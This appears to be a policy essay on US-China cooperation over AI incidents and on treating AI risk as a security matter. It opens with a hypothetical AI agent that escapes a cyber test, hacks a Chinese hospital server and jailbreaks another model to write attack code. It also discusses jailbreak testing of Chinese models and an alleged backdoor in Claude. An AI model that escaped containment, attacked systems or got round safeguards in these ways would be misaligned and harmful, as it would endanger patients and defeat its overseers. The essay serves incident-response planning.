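The hardest difference is that many AI problems have no patch. When a company fixes a flaw in its software, every customer can install the same fix. A jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, may work on several companies' models, and each company has to find its own remedy. Nobody can recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded. A dangerous capability isn't a fault, since a model that is good at finding flaws in utility software may be working as its developer intended. Utilities that are warned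 about it can speed up work on their defenses, but the warning won't come with a fix to install.

### One incident report, field by field

Suppose an agent built on an unreleased American model escapes from a cyber test and enters the patient-booking server of a hospital in Chengdu. It gets in through a flaw that the booking software's maker doesn't know about, and jailbreaks another company's commercial model to write some of the attack code. The laboratory notices three hours later and stops the agent, but cannot rule out that a copy is still running.

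American officials should write their notice on the assumption that Chinese government hackers will read it. Each field then has to help the hospital more than it helps them:

| Field | Entry in this case | Help to defenders | Help to attackers | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time and status | 02:10 to 05:10 UTC; first report, may change | High | Almost none | China's response team |
| Origin | Escaped from an American laboratory's test; nobody sent it | High | Low | China's response team |
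| Traces | Network addresses, accounts and file codes | Very high | Low | China's response team |
| Affected system | The hospital's booking server | High for the hospital | Moderate until the hospital closes the hole | China's response team, for the hospital only |
| Flaw and workaround | Name and version of the software; switch off remote login | High | Moderate | Its maker first, then China's response team within hours |
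| Working attack code | Withheld | Low, except for the maker | Very high | The software's maker |
| Jailbreak | Withheld | Low, except for the model's developer | High | The commercial model's developer |
| Capability | Withheld: test scores and how the testers equipped the agent | Low in the first hours | High | Nobody outside the laboratory and its government |
| Transcript | Withheld, with a sealed copy for later review | Moderate | Very high | The laboratory |
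| Current state | Agent stopped; one copy may still be running | Very high | Low | China's response team |
| Request | Block these addresses, save the logs, call this engineer | High | Almost none | China's response team |

The entry on the flaw is the hardest. The hospital needs the workaround at once, but a skilled hacker who reads "switch off remote login" will know where to look. Waiting for a patch would protect the software's other users but leave the hospital exposed to a copy of the agent. In this case the officials should send the workaround without the attack code, and the maker should warn its other customers at about the same time. If the agent had already gone and nobody else was at risk, the officials could reasonably give the maker a few days first.

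China's defenders would also like to know how capable the agent is. The notice can meet much of that need without giving any test scores by listing steps for them to take, such as checking every computer that shares a password with the booking server.

The traces should be handled carefully because a spy agency could later imitate them to make its own break-in look like the work of another escaped agent. The hospital can guard against this by withholding one detail, such as the name of a file the agent left behind, and asking the laboratory to supply it. A correct answer would show that the laboratory has the agent's records, but it would not show that the escape was an accident.

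The same form would work if a Chinese AI agent entered an American hospital's network, though the two governments will probably disagree about some of the fields. For example, if Chinese officials won't name the affected software without permission from the ministry that collects reports of software flaws, it is better for Washington to learn that in a drill than during a real incident.

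## How treating AI risk as a security matter changes cooperation

Officials can see an escaped AI agent as an engineering failure or as a national security threat. If they see it as an engineering failure, the laboratory and a response team can discuss most of what happened, but if they see it as a security threat, intelligence agencies get involved and may classify the details. Britain, the United States and China have all treated AI more as a security matter since 2025, and experts disagree about whether this helps or hinders cooperation between Washington and Beijing.

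### How an issue becomes a security issue

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitization in the late 1990s, arguing that an issue becomes a security issue when someone succeeds in presenting it as one. A speaker, usually a political leader, claims that something threatens the survival of a state, a population or something else that people value. An audience, such as voters or a parliament, has to accept the claim. If it does, the speaker can justify exceptional measures, such as secrecy or emergency powers, that people would normally resist.

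The theory does not depend on how large the threat is. De Wilde and a colleague later compared traffic accidents, which killed about 150,000 people a year in 56 countries, with terrorism, which killed about 5,300 a year worldwide between 1994 and 2004. Governments deal with traffic accidents through ordinary regulation and with terrorism through exceptional powers. A securitized threat can also be real, as the AI break-ins of 2026 were.

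Some later scholars focus less on speeches than on routines, such as which agencies attend a meeting and which documents they classify. Many think securitization is harmful because it shields leaders from scrutiny. But Anatol Lieven, who writes on security policy, wants governments to treat climate change as a security matter, partly so that military officers, whom conservatives tend to respect, will speak out about it. The debate over treating AI as a security matter is similar.

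### New names for the institutes

On February 14, 2025, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that Britain's AI Safety Institute, founded in November 2023, would become the AI Security Institute. His speech had most of the elements of securitization theory: a minister, a threat from weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and an audience of security officials. But it had hardly any exceptional measures. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* quotes Kyle as promising that the institute's work "won't change". The institute gained a team on criminal misuse, shared with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

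The government also said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the team had never centered on these subjects. But eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* calls the change a significant departure from the original mandate, and in 2023 the government had listed bias and misinformation among the risks to study. Kyle still allowed that danger could come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) objected to the defense partnership because vulnerabilities in frontier models could themselves endanger national security.

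In June 2025, U.S. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The mandate in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) includes a lot of security work, even though Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", which sounds like a promise to treat AI less as a security matter. CAISI was to assess "adversary" AI systems, look for backdoors and foreign influence in them, and help ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

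An early draft of the announcement gave the center largely the same responsibilities as before, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). But Carvao (2025) saw priorities shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. The final mandate mostly supports Carvao's view, although CAISI kept the job of testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.

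CAISI changed its name again in the autumn of 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the federal government adopted Trump's term "super intelligence" (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*). Its mandate is almost word for word the one from 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI" (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*).

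The institutes' international network also dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The neutral name would suit a group that included rivals, but China is still not a member. The new names did not cause its absence, since the network left China out at its launch in November 2024, when both institutes still had "safety" in their titles. It would also have been hard to know whom in China to invite. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that Beijing still has no agency with clear authority to evaluate frontier models.

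### Money, staff and published tests

Congress had allowed the American safety institute up to $10 million in 2024, and CAISI received the same amount for 2026, so the new mandate brought little new money at first. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the total at about $15 million because it also counts a $10 million loan spread over two years. It estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it, or $26 million for a minimal version.

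The British institute is much larger than its American counterpart. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the British institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The two funding ratios agree if only the second includes the loan, and they imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

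Rivalry with China seems to help an agency ask for money. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the administration asked Congress to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million for 2027, partly for "analyzing frontier PRC models". The same request would cut the total budget of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, by 28 percent, excluding projects that individual members of Congress had added.

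Treating AI risk as a security matter has not given CAISI stable leadership. In April 2026, the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. His successor resigned within months, and by November the head of NIST was also running CAISI. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared political interference with the findings, while others thought closeness to the president might bring prominence and funding.

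The center's published tests have changed more than its budget has. In 2024, the American and British institutes published a joint test of OpenAI's o1. Since the American institute was renamed CAISI, every model assessment on NIST's list of its publications has covered a Chinese model. CAISI also has agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but much less of that work is public.

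In June 2026, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to the White House about the pause, and his office called for the reports to resume. NIST's list includes assessments of three Chinese models released after the order, as well as guidance on responding to incidents during AI training and testing, so the Associated Press's later statement that the center had stopped publishing its research is too strong. But some content did disappear. In *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026), the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats complain that CAISI no longer publishes findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese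 models.

### A classified test

The executive order, signed on June 2, made part of the testing secret. National security agencies will use a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Companies can voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before release. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the order puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge and gives NIST only a consulting role.

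Classifying the benchmark is defensible, because a published threshold could reveal what American agencies can do or defend against. But the secrecy now extends to the voluntary framework, which the White House completed in August without releasing, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in November the White House declined, despite an earlier agreement, to produce key documents for a nonprofit that had sued for them.

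American officials won't show the framework to other Americans, so they can hardly explain it to Chinese officials. This makes Bessent's plan to exchange best practices for testing models before release harder to carry out. American officials could still offer NIST's public guidance, but Chinese officials would know that it doesn't include the tests Washington relies on most.

### Testing a rival's models

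CAISI's first study of DeepSeek, in 2025, compared three of the Chinese company's models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that the DeepSeek models did worse on nearly all the benchmarks and were far easier to hijack or jailbreak. They also repeated inaccurate Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models. NIST later tested another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, and found it highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

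Capability estimates from CAISI, a government center, hold up fairly well, even though its mandate to secure American dominance gives it an obvious interest in finding Chinese models weak. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that DeepSeek's own paper put the lag at three to six months, and describes that as broadly consistent with an overall American lead of about seven months. CAISI (2026) also judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 similar to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in hacking ability, and UK AISI reached the same result on its narrower cyber tasks.

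In July 2026, the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released the model on July 16 and planned to let anyone download its weights by July 27. CAISI (2026) published the results on July 23. K3 never gained full control of the target software in 41 tasks, while the best models did so in about 20. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts.

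Defenders in any country, including China, could use that warning before the weights became public. The institutes also acknowledged that they could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and that they had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure those models' full ability. Moonshot can repeat part of the test itself because one of the two benchmarks is public.

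Xiao reports, without describing the evidence, that China's vulnerability database identified a backdoor in Claude. It is therefore hard to tell whether this was a deliberate backdoor, an ordinary flaw or a political accusation. The accusation closely resembles what CAISI is mandated to look for in Chinese systems. Xiao worries that such reciprocal actions, along with American restrictions on Chinese robots and power equipment, could become a cycle that undermines the dialogue. Tests like the one on K3 carry less of this risk because the accused company can check the result.

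CAISI's role in these tests makes it an awkward partner for China. The Asia Society considers CAISI's expertise indispensable to serious talks on evaluating models, but thinks its sometimes politicized assessments of Chinese companies make it a difficult formal counterpart. Chinese engineers would find it even harder to talk to the National Security Agency, which has both offensive and defensive duties.

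### The June export order

Anthropic restricted access to its most capable model before the government intervened. In April 2026, it began sharing Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a program that helps organizations find and fix flaws in their own systems. The project grew to 150 organizations in 15 countries. None was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access, according to Brookings.

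On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that block sensitive questions about hacking and biology. Three days later, the US government used export control law to restrict foreign access to Fable and Mythos. The Asia Society links the order to fears that foreign adversaries could jailbreak Fable. In response, Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public altogether. By mid-July, the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users.

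This is the clearest exceptional measure so far because it cut off foreign users, including those in allied countries, from a product already on sale. The partial reversal suggests that some of the audience did not accept the measure, though officials may instead have become satisfied with Fable's safeguards.

In an August letter, a group of US senators asked for a clear public framework on access (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). They warned that a "black-box" process could make American models look unreliable, according to CyberScoop, and noted that the share price of a Chinese laboratory on a US trade blacklist had nearly doubled while the controls were in force. Share prices rise for many reasons, so this is weak evidence that customers switched. The senators also mentioned that Hugging Face used a Chinese model after its break-in, but the export order was not the reason. Still, a foreign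 company that lost access to Fable overnight would have good reason to keep a downloadable Chinese model in reserve.

### Competing international bodies

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed its founding agreement at a conference in Shanghai. Asia Times (2026) reports 28 partner countries, presumably excluding China. The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. It had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026.

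Li proposed WAICO about five months before Pax Silica existed, so the dates don't support seeing it as China's answer to Pax Silica, though Xiao says some in Washington do. American chip restrictions, which began in 2022, are a more plausible grievance, and China also wants influence over AI rules for its own sake. The two bodies also do different work, since Pax Silica is mainly about supply chains, while Chinese officials describe WAICO as a platform for innovation.

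A smaller Chinese project could matter more for joint testing. In July, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, invited organizations around the world to pool their evaluation methods and benchmarks. If many countries join and the existing network stays closed to China, laboratories may face two sets of tests whose scores are hard to compare.

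China also treats AI risk as a security matter. Xi devoted one of the four main parts of his Shanghai speech to AI safety, and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so officials in Beijing may care less about the British institute's new name than British critics do.

### Has the security framing helped?

Those who think treating AI risk as a security matter has helped cooperation can point to the 2026 dialogue. Brookings calls Anthropic's announcement about Mythos, which was about hacking, the turning point for restarting talks. Within weeks of it, the two presidents were discussing AI in Beijing. Two years earlier, without such a scare, the Geneva talks had ended with no date for another round. One success and one failure can't prove much, especially because the governments and the technology had both changed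 in between.

Secrecy can also make some tests possible. The Asia Society reports that since April 2024, the US National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a Top Secret setting. An open institute could not have asked the most revealing questions. The work also produced filters for dangerous nuclear requests, and the method for building them is being passed to other companies. But this cooperation began while the American institute still had "safety" in its name, so it did not depend on the later change in framing from safety to security.

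On the other side, Xiao writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer chances to meet, and that they need to be able to talk without fearing trouble when they later travel. Some Chinese commentators expect little from the official talks. Chen Xia, a columnist quoted by Asia Times, predicted "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and no American concessions on technology. The prediction was too pessimistic about the incident channel, but it shows how easily a Chinese audience can see safety talks as another way to contain China.

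The British case suggests that treating AI risk as a security matter need not lead to secrecy. Britain's AI Security Institute has continued to publish, while the American center, which doesn't have "security" in its name, has published less about American models. Who controls publication probably matters more than the framing. Britain's institute belongs to its science ministry, whereas the American order put security agencies and the Treasury in charge. Britain also has less reason for secrecy, because most of the leading models are American.

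Fear of AI seems to have brought the leaders to the table, and secrecy now limits what their officials can bring with them. The two views make different predictions about what happens next:

| Evidence | If security framing mainly helps | If it mainly harms | By early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reports on American models | Resume once the framework is ready | Stay on hold | No clear sign of a return |
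| CAISI's new money | Also pays for methods it can share abroad | Goes to secret work and tests of rivals | Administration has asked for $28 million |
| Talks after new restrictions | Continue | Lapse | Channel agreed after the June order; November session unconfirmed |
| Cyber risks in the talks | Advance first, because leaders care most | Stall, because agencies won't share | No public detail |

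None of these results would be conclusive alone. For example, quick progress on child protection would not show that security framing had held back the cyber talks. Xiao expects subjects like child protection to be the least sensitive, so progress on them may just be easier.

A more informative test would keep the subject the same and change only the secrecy. American officials could give Beijing NIST's public guidance on incidents during AI training and testing and ask for China's equivalent. If Beijing refused even that, American classification could not be the main obstacle. If Chinese engineers replied in detail and the talks then stopped at the classified benchmark, classification probably would be the main obstacle.
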